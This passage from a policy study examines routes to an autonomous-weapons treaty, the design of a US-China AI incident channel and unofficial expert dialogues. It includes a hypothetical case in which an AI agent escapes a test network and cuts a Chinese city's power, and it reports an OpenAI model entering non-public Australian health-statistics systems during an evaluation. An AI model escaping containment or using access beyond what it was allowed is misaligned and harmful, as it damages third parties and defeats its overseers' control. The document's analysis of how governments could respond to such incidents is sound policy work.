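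The war in Ukraine has shown how little such treaties can do when a country with a large army has not joined and its neighbours feel threatened. Russia has laid mines on a vast scale. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and later anti-personnel mines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty.

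Autonomous weapons would be an even harder case than mines. Mines were an old technology that many generals thought they could do without, whereas armed forces expect autonomy to become more valuable. Doctors could show ministers the injuries mines caused, but investigators may be unable to prove that software chose the target. Members of a treaty could also destroy mines in front of witnesses, while a drone's software is much harder to check.

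An outside treaty could still affect military powers through their allies and suppliers. If Germany and the Netherlands banned systems that target people, an American manufacturer might have to sell them a different version, and American commanders would need separate rules for joint operations. That influence depends on whether such allies join. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand have been among the strongest supporters of a protocol, but it would matter much less to a manufacturer if they refused to buy a weapon than if several large NATO members did.

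| Route | Main gain | Main loss if military powers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus in the CCW | The main weapons producers help write the rules | No protocol, or a text too weak to change what they do |
| Vote in the General Assembly | Every UN member takes part and no state has a veto | Wide support on paper, with the producers unbound |
| Treaty among the willing | Strict rules, quickly | Members accept limits that their likely enemies do not |

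Supporters could sensibly use the Geneva talks until 2028 while preparing one of the other routes. They could decide in advance what would count as failure, such as an experts' draft that still contains no ban on unpredictable weapons after the session in August and September 2027. Without such a test, they may accept another two-year mandate because each small advance makes the talks hard to leave.

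They would also need to look for a host before the talks fail. Canada took 14 months to get from its first meeting to a signed treaty and Norway took 22, and both governments were willing to spend money and annoy the United States. Austria has the most experience, having drafted the landmine treaty and led the campaign on autonomous weapons in New York. But it is not in NATO, so a co-host from the alliance would have a better chance of bringing in the countries whose purchases and military bases matter to the United States.

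## Setting up a direct channel between Washington and Beijing

A direct line between Washington and Beijing needs the consent of only two governments, while a protocol on autonomous weapons needs the consent of 128 parties. But if the two governments disagree about how the line should work, there is no chair who can issue a draft. They agreed to set up an incident channel for AI in September 2026, and each published a single sentence about it.

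### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials held the first formal talks in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology companies.

The two sides also wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and treated the talks mainly as a way to manage security risks. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as earlier climate talks had done. That could make an AI dialogue fragile. China suspended its climate talks with the United States,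 along with several military ones, in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024, at the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In their accounts of the meeting, both governments affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì* reported. The statement was narrow and included no means of verification, but both presidents had publicly endorsed the same point. A year later, neither government voted for the General Assembly's broader resolution on human control over nuclear command systems.

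Official talks on AI then stopped, though experts kept meeting unofficially. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

Donald Trump and Xi restarted the official talks in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Over the summer, officials made contact at meetings of the G20, which the United States was chairing. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at one in North Carolina, where both countries signed principles on emerging technologies. Domino Theory's *Where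 the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the likely American lead for the talks that followed in September.

Those talks took place in New York, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The visit produced the agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, while China was hosting the APEC summit.

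| Talks | Host | Part played by a third country | Published result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Switzerland | Provided the venue | No joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Peru, as APEC host | Provided the occasion | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China | None reported | Agreement to hold a dialogue |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | United States | None reported | A dialogue and an incident channel |
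| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China, as APEC host | None reported | Separate statements on human control |

There is no public sign that Switzerland or Peru carried messages or suggested wording. In 2026 Washington and Beijing took turns hosting the talks instead of meeting in a neutral country. Middle powers that hope to broker an agreement on AI therefore have to explain what they could add to talks that the two governments already hold by themselves.

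### Two accounts of each agreement

After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own account, which diplomats call a *readout*. When a commitment appears in both readouts, both governments have publicly acknowledged making it, but either can later deny anything that appears only in the other's readout.

The Chinese and U.S. texts from September match on the main points. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) records an agreement to set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses almost the same wording, but with "Super Intelligence (SI)" in place of "AI".

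The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. China did not confirm this. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, its foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", which commits China to nothing. The difference continued at the Shenzhen meeting, where, in Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Trump proposed more cooperation on "super intelligence" while Xi talked about the risks of artificial intelligence.

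The name used for the technology makes little practical difference for now, but it could matter once officials define what the channel covers. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could say the software involved was an ordinary program and not a "super intelligence". Negotiators can prevent this if they define incidents by their effects, whatever each side calls the technology.

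The accounts of Shenzhen differ more seriously. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes a CNBC interview from 20 November in which Bessent gave three different descriptions of what Trump and Xi had agreed about military AI. The first was that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, the second that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and the third that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

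These rules would have different effects. Suppose a general approves an operation, and a swarm of drones then selects and attacks 200 targets without further human approval. The general has kept the last rule, because a human launched the operation, but has broken the first, because the drones made 200 military decisions alone. He has also broken the second if each attack counts as a major action. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also raised the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

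China has not publicly accepted any of the three. As Global Times (2026) reported it, Xi's call to keep AI under human control did not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included Bessent's claim. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but the White House did not respond before publication when Frudd's newspaper asked for more detail.

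The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the stronger commitment, although it covers much less, because both governments published it and the action it concerns is easy to recognise. The Shenzhen understanding might still be real, since leaders sometimes agree in private on things that their officials take months to write down. But neither Chinese nor American commanders could find out from any public document what Xi has promised.

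To write the understanding down, both armed forces would have to choose which decisions to reserve for humans. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without such limits commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or widen a war. The US Congress could settle part of the question for American forces, but it has not passed the two bills Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in the use of military AI.

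Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The known agenda is mostly trade. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) lists tariff cuts and their trade truce, which expires in January, as likely topics. The two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan would be an obvious place to set out how the incident channel will work, though neither side has said the plan will cover this.

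### What earlier lines can teach

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, during which diplomatic messages between the leaders took hours to arrive. Their negotiators signed a short memorandum in Geneva in June 1963, and the line opened that August. It carried text rather than speech because the governments feared that leaders who spoke to each other directly might misunderstand a translation or answer too quickly.

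The memorandum and its annex dealt with several questions that the AI channel leaves open. Each government promised to deliver any message promptly to its own leader. Each wrote in its own language and, through its embassy, supplied the other capital with the tapes needed to decode its messages. Operators tested the line every hour by sending literary passages and other harmless text.

The hotline proved its value during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war, so President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where they were going and why. The message worked partly because Johnson sent it while the aircraft were on their way, and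 partly because Soviet forces nearby could watch what the aircraft did.

A leaders' hotline is unsuited to routine business, so in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Staff in each capital exchanged notices about missile launches and arms treaties day and night, using standard forms. Regular traffic kept the operators in practice, and sending a launch notice was less politically embarrassing than a call between presidents. The links also survived bad relations. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending notices of missile launches under an older agreement.

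In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to also use the centres for serious cyber incidents. Three years later the Obama administration sent a message through them about Russian interference in the American election. The message got through, but the channel could not make Moscow admit anything. A channel for incidents is useful when a government has true information that its rival would want, but much less useful when the rival has acted on purpose.

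Another problem, judging by China's record, is that its officials may not answer. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. In 2008 the two countries' defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link. But in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

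Better equipment would not have changed either outcome, because a Chinese officer may have no authority to speak before the leadership has settled its position, and refusing a call can be a deliberate way of showing anger. Chinese officials have also argued that crisis lines make the United States more willing to send ships and aircraft close to China's coast, because it expects to be able to defuse any incident with a call. That objection is weaker for AI accidents, which neither government intends and which can begin in either country. China might still suspect that American companies would take more risks with their models if Washington could explain away any resulting accidents.

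### Designing the channel

Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. The governments have publicly agreed only on the channel's existence and general purpose. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert. The governments also have not publicly settled how to authenticate a message, what it must contain, whether the recipient must reply or how to test the line.

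The hardest question is what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. Too low a threshold would fill the channel with minor faults until the people who read it stopped paying attention, while too high a threshold would leave officials spending the first hours of a crisis arguing about whether to send anything.

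Two levels of notice would make that choice easier. Officials would have to report at once any event in which an AI system enters or damages another country's power supply, hospitals, financial networks or armed forces. They could report less urgent events, such as the theft of a dangerous model, at regular meetings. Bessent's description covers only warnings about the sender's own models. A country under attack often doesn't know whose model is responsible, so the channel should also let it ask whether the other's model was involved.

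Whether a message leads to action depends on which office handles it at each end. China's foreign ministry is a natural contact, but its diplomats cannot order a company to stop a model. The US Treasury has led the talks under Trump, but it is not an obvious place to send a cyber alert at night. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through, agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Each government could give the job to an office that already works around the clock, with a list of people to call at any hour in the armed forces, the cyber agency and the leader's staff.

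The AI channel may overlap with a planned military one. In the September agreement, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A drone that fires by mistake would concern both channels. The simplest remedy is for each channel's operators to copy urgent messages to the other's, so that nobody has to decide during a crisis whether the problem is military or civilian.

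Authentication matters more than it did in 1963 because AI can imitate a minister's voice, and an uncontrolled AI agent in a government's network might send messages from a real account. The governments could use a dedicated text link with codes exchanged in advance through their embassies. For the most serious messages, the receiving office could also call the sender's embassy for confirmation.

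A fixed form would let a tired duty officer write the first message in a few minutes. It could ask for:

- the time of the event and the systems affected
- the network addresses and accounts that the AI system used
- whether the system is still running, and how to shut it out
- what the sender does not yet know
- the time of the next message

None of this would require a company to reveal how its model works. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges of this kind.

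The practical details in the form also help to make the message believable. A government that had ordered an attack would have every reason to call it an accident, so a bare denial proves very little. Suppose that the victim thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. It expects an innocent government to deny responsibility 90 per cent of the time and a guilty one 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a denial lowers the estimate only to

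(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.47,

or 47 per cent. A message that tells the victim how to expel the intruder is different, because a real attacker would lose its access by sending it. If an innocent government would send such a message 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one 10 per cent, the estimate falls to 11 per cent. An attacker with several ways into a network might still give up one to protect the others, so the victim should keep looking.

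The parties could set separate deadlines for acknowledging a message and replying to it. The duty officer would have to acknowledge every message within, say, 15 minutes, and could do so without political permission. The government would then have a few hours to reply, even if only to say that it was still investigating. China's leaders could refuse to follow these rules in a crisis, just as the country's defence minister refused a call in 2023, but their silence would then be a visible breach rather than a possible technical fault.

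Tests should cover the people as well as the equipment. A daily exchange of test messages shows that the line works and that somebody is reading it. A yearly exercise with an invented accident would show whether the duty officer can reach someone with the authority to act. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend supplementing the line with a permanent dialogue in which officials would agree on definitions, share information regularly, set notification procedures and review each incident.

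Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see a benefit. The record partly supports them, since China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but the two sides resumed them in 2024. The lesson for AI may be to keep the emergency line legally separate from the meetings, so that a government can leave the talks without switching off the line.

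### A power cut, hour by hour

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that it was unclear how Washington or Beijing would reassure the other if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure. A hypothetical case involving an American company and a Chinese power grid shows which steps would take time. The reasoning would be the same if the countries were reversed.

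| Hour | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unusual | During a test of hacking skills, an AI agent escapes from a closed network and rents a server in Malaysia |
| 2 | The agent enters the maintenance network of a power company | Nobody has noticed |
| 3 | It opens switches at a substation, and 200,000 homes lose power | Nobody has noticed |
| 4 | Engineers restore power by hand and find commands sent from abroad | Nobody has noticed |
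| 6 | Investigators trace the commands through Malaysia to an American cloud account | Nobody has noticed |
| 7 | Military officers prepare options for retaliation | The company sees strange traffic and stops the agent |
| 9 | The leadership calls a meeting for hour 12 | The company tells the US government |
| 10 | The duty officer acknowledges an American message | The government sends the agent's addresses and accounts |
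| 11 | Engineers use them to find and close two hidden points of entry | The company searches its records for other targets |
| 12 | Leaders decide how to respond | Officials send a second message |

At hour 12, China's leaders know that the agent has stopped, and their own engineers have checked part of the American explanation. They may still demand compensation or suspect that an intelligence service was behind the test. But they have a reason to wait, which they would lack if they knew only that commands from the United States had cut off a Chinese city's power.

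The channel itself is at greatest risk at hour 6. If China asks then whether the United States is responsible, American officials will check with their own agencies, find nothing, and be tempted to deny responsibility. Three hours later the company will tell them otherwise, and their correction will look like an admission of guilt. The right reply at hour 6 is that no government agency has so far reported such an operation, that officials are asking the companies, and that they will write again within two hours.

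If the company doesn't disclose an incident, the governments have nothing to share over the channel. A real case suggests how likely that is. On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on the country's public health insurance. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reported. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion.

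Those 84 days include whatever time OpenAI needed to discover what its model had done, so they don't show how long the company knowingly waited, but the effect on the victim is the same. In the invented case, a warning that took 84 days would have arrived about 2,000 hours after the leaders' meeting, and a faster line between the two capitals would have shortened that delay by a few minutes.

An incident channel depends on domestic rules. Each government would need to require its AI companies to report a serious cross-border incident within hours of finding it, and to monitor their AI agents closely enough to detect it quickly. A company may hesitate to report an incident if doing so could bring a fine or a lawsuit, so the law could penalise late reports more heavily than early ones. Washington and Beijing could make these rules independently, and each could reasonably ask to see the other's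 rules before relying on the channel.

Officials also need to accept that companies in their own country may be at fault. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, which he called dangerous, but OpenAI has admitted that its agents had broken into websites. If American officials assume that only Chinese models cause harm, they may spend the first hours of an incident looking in the wrong country.

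### What a third party could add

An outside government can carry messages between rivals in a crisis, as Switzerland does for the United States and Iran. Switzerland represents American interests in Iran because the United States has no embassy there. In January 2020, after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Washington and Tehran exchanged messages through the Swiss while continuing to threaten each other in public.

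The case for such a relay between Washington and Beijing is much weaker. The two countries have embassies in each other's capitals, and their presidents met three times in 2026. A broker would add a step to every message and another chance of a leak or mistranslation. In the power grid case, China's leaders met two hours after the first American message, and a Swiss ambassador might have spent one of those hours finding the right official.

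A relay could still help if one side stopped answering for political reasons. A Chinese minister who had publicly refused to speak to the Americans might accept a note from Singapore or Switzerland without appearing to give in. The two governments could agree in advance to use the relay only as a backup, when a message had gone unacknowledged for an hour. This would take little to set up, though Beijing may dislike an arrangement that assumes it won't answer.

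Some middle powers might hope for a larger role, investigating an incident and judging whether it was an accident, but they would probably struggle to get the evidence. They would need the victim's network records and the company's test data, which neither government is likely to give to foreigners during a crisis. They would also have to convince both sides that they would report a deliberate attack if they found one. Kydd's work on mediators suggests that this is difficult for a country known mainly for wanting peace, because such a country has a reason to call every intrusion an accident.

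Outsiders can be more useful before anything goes wrong. A broker could write 20 short descriptions of fictional incidents and ask each government in private which ones it would report, and how fast. If both would report 12 of the 20, the broker could draft a definition that covers those 12 and leave the rest for later. Neither government would have to tell the other how it answered on the remaining eight. The broker's country could also host the yearly exercise, with officials from both capitals playing their own roles.

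Third countries also have interests at stake. The agent in the invented case passed through a server in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government might have shut it down at hour 2 if anyone had told them. Australia had no part in the test that led a model into Australian health statistics. A line that connects only Washington and Beijing doesn't help Malaysia or Australia, so governments that want protection from such accidents have a better reason to ask for copies of the warnings than to offer to be go-betweens.

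## Running unofficial talks between experts from rival states

American and Chinese experts kept meeting between May 2024 and May 2026, while their governments held no formal dialogue on AI. Unofficial talks cannot commit a state to anything, so a government or institute that organises them has to plan how the results will reach someone with the power to act.

### What experts can do that officials cannot

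If a diplomat suggests a compromise in a formal meeting, the other side may treat it as an offer, but a government can disown a suggestion made by an expert in unofficial talks. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the main US-China dialogue on AI and security, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" over the results of such talks. For example, a retired American general could ask whether China would keep AI agents out of the networks that warn of a missile attack. If the Chinese experts dismissed the idea, the US government would learn of their opposition without having made a proposal.

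Edelman added that officials rarely have time to discuss one subject for 100 hours. Experts can spend that time on definitions. The American and Chinese teams in his dialogue found that they used the same words differently, so they wrote parallel glossaries, one for each side. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared that August and gained nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The work is slow. At a Munich meeting in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks but exchanged definitions of only nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

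Recording both sides' definitions of a term can expose a disagreement that a shared phrase would hide. If one side defines "human control" as a person approving the whole operation and the other as a person approving each strike, negotiators know what they still have to settle.

Experts can also keep talking when governments stop, although politics still affects their meetings. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that new sanctions made meetings harder to hold.

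### The main series on AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists who worry about extreme risks. The founders include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Each meeting produces a short public statement, which participants sign by name. In Beijing in 2024, they called for red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In Venice that September, they asked states to prepare for emergencies and fund research on independent verification, according to a summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

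Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported that the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, called on governments and researchers to keep advanced AI under human control. The fifth, in London, addressed cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. These statements show that prominent Chinese and Western scientists share some fears. But many of the same people return each time, so their agreement is weak evidence of what more sceptical colleagues think.

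The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy deals with military AI and includes more former officials. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, has led the American team. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest, and the Berggruen Institute have funded the dialogue. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds since October 2019.

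The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a private mediation organisation in Geneva, works with the same Tsinghua centre, but its talks are between Chinese and European experts. At four meetings in 2024 and 2025, the experts worked through hypothetical cases, including one in which military software mistakes a civilian ship for a threat. They concluded that armed forces should slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave time for human judgement, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

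| Series | Conveners and known funders | Main output | Latest meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Safe AI Forum, a non-profit group, with local partners | Signed statements | London, the fifth in the series |
| US-China dialogue on AI and national security | Brookings and Tsinghua; Minderoo and Berggruen | Parallel glossaries and research papers | Geneva, 17 June 2026, between full rounds |
| China-Europe dialogue on AI and international security | HD and Tsinghua | Summary of risks and proposals | Geneva, 17 June 2026, to prepare further talks |
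| International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety | Singapore's government | Singapore Consensus | Singapore, 18 and 19 May 2026 |

One Tsinghua centre takes part in both security dialogues, so similar Chinese answers in the two may come from the same few people. A new convener could learn more by finding another Chinese partner.

### Singapore as a host

Singapore is a practical venue because Chinese and American citizens can both make short visits without a visa. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended its first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, on 26 April 2025.

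The American participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, along with university researchers. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. Testing institutes from Britain, Japan and South Korea also sent people, so the meeting was partly Track 1.5. However, the list of contributors includes no US federal agency or Chinese ministry.

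*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft that a planning committee prepared from existing research agendas. The committee had eight members, three of them from American universities and two from Tsinghua. All participants could comment on the draft, and the writers revised it over several rounds, in writing and in person. Contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers. The text covers technical research and leaves out policy, so participants did not have to discuss export controls or what their governments should do.

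The Consensus also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where a developer gains little by keeping safety work secret. It compares cooperation in these areas to the way rival aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Possible areas include verification methods, standards for managing risk, thresholds for unacceptable danger and some ways of evaluating models.

This idea draws on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), two of whom helped write the Consensus. Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation can make AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or let someone plant a hidden weakness in shared software. They consider verification methods and shared protocols the most suitable subjects, but note that tests of whether a model can help with chemical or biological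 weapons may involve sensitive security information. Rivals could still agree on how many attempts a model gets and what counts as success, while keeping the test questions and scores to themselves.

Chinese organisations had a larger part in the second meeting, in May 2026, although Singapore had joined the American-led Pax Silica group in December 2025. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese organisations and four from American ones. One of the three lead writers was a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, whereas none of the writing coordinators in 2025 had worked for a Chinese organisation. Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei also joined the contributors, though DeepSeek is not on either year's list.

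*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updates the earlier text and adds a section on helping society withstand AI failures and misuse. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. But Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them, which a list of research priorities cannot supply.

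### People, rules and topics

A convener needs participants whom decision-makers will listen to and who can spot a weak technical argument. Former officials often meet the first requirement and engineers the second. Xue Lan, who helped plan both Singapore meetings, also chairs a Chinese government expert committee on AI governance. Continuity between meetings also helps. Tsinghua keeps a pool of nearly 30 experts, so someone who misses a meeting can still follow the work.

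Participants must know in advance who may quote them. Many private meetings use the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams went further and published nothing for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped start their dialogue, thinks this privacy and the dinners built trust.

He also valued the early memos in which each side described how military AI might fail. A government that believes its rival does not understand these failures may expect the rival to rush out unsafe systems and feel pressure to do the same. The memos gave each team a reason to doubt that belief.

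Subjects like these reveal fairly little, because experts can describe how AI fails in general without identifying which weapons have the fault. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that unofficial talks could disclose capabilities a government wants to keep secret. Invented scenarios reduce that risk. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who designed games for the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, left it unclear which country had caused an accident and sometimes put Americans and Chinese on the same team. Conveners can also choose a narrow civilian subject, as in the one-day meeting held in Vienna in December 2025 and described in the GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026).

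Talks between American and Chinese experts are often easier to hold in a third country. The United States has refused visas to some Chinese researchers with links to military institutions, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

Export controls apply to unofficial talks too. A month before the 2025 Singapore conference, the US government added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List of restricted organisations, which had included Huawei since 2019. One of the academy's researchers was among the listed contributors. Americans can generally discuss published research with people from such organisations, but may need a licence to give them unpublished technical details or software. A convener should have a lawyer check the participants and slides before anyone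 travels.

Finally, somebody has to take the results to both governments. The experts in the China-Europe talks recommended inviting officials from defence and foreign ministries as observers. This gets the results to governments more directly, but the officials' presence may make participants more guarded, so the convener could hold some sessions without them.

Both teams should also approve a written note of what they agreed. In December 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told President John F. Kennedy that an American negotiator had privately said two to four inspections a year would be enough for a nuclear test ban. Kennedy replied that the negotiator remembered saying eight to ten. A shared note could have prevented the argument about what the American had said, though it would not have settled the dispute over inspections.

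### What Pugwash changed in Moscow

The best evidence that unofficial talks can change policy comes from the Cold War. In 1957, 22 scientists from both sides met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons, and later conferences took the village's name. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives, memoirs and interviews to study the influence of Pugwash and similar groups.

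One of Evangelista's cases is missile defence. American scientists argued at Pugwash and in a smaller study group that defences would push the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected that argument when American leaders put it to him in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Evangelista credits Soviet scientists from these meetings with bringing the argument back to the Soviet Union. The expense and poor performance of missile defences also contributed to the treaty.

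His evidence on nuclear testing is more direct. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, had met many American scientists through unofficial groups. In 1986 he helped arrange for a private American organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet leaders had long regarded foreign monitoring on their territory as a cover for spying. Economic trouble gave Gorbachev a reason to want less military competition, but Velikhov's contacts, not the economy, explain why he let a private group do the monitoring.

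Evangelista argues that a country's political system affects how much outside experts can achieve. In the centralised Soviet state, few scientists could reach the leader, but if they convinced him, he could change policy quickly. American scientists could reach many officials and members of Congress, but had to persuade far more of them. This is why the Soviet Union could stop nuclear testing for 18 months from August 1985 while the United States continued.

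China's system is also centralised, which suggests that one Chinese participant with access to the leadership may matter more than ten without it. But access doesn't guarantee influence. While IDAIS was meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, received Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who took part in the dialogue (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC*, 2025). Chen belongs to the Politburo, the party's top group of about two dozen leaders. The meeting shows that a senior politician was willing to listen, or at least to be seen listening, but it isn't evidence of influence.

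### Did experts prepare the 2024 nuclear statement?

People involved in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have linked it to Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said the experts had reached the same view and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest, the dialogue's funder, went further and said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

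The experts agreed before the two presidents did. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the official talks of May 2024, recorded their shared view that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. But no public document shows that either president or his negotiators took the idea from the experts.

The experts did not need to persuade the American side. The US government had already adopted the principle in its 2022 nuclear policy, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. If the experts influenced anyone, it was probably officials in Beijing, whom they may have reassured that the American proposal was not a trap. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the influence of Velikhov's sensors. Forrest's claim is weaker still, because the first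 terms the two teams discussed concerned weapons and autonomy in general rather than nuclear command.

The first official meeting counts against China-US Focus's broader claim that unofficial dialogues laid "an important foundation" for official ones. By May 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met nine times, yet the two governments arrived in Geneva with different expectations of the agenda. Ryan Hass, a member of the American team, called the meeting "shambolic". The unofficial talks had produced people who understood both sides, but the governments did not use those people well enough to agree on what the meeting was for.

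### Spokesmen, leaks and false reassurance

Some critics doubt that Chinese participants are independent. Tsinghua's centre does research for several Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. During the June 2026 meetings in Geneva, China's disarmament ambassador briefed the centre's delegation on official positions, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Participates in International AI Conferences and Academic Exchanges in Geneva* (2026). American participants could therefore mistake the government's position for a scholar's private opinion.

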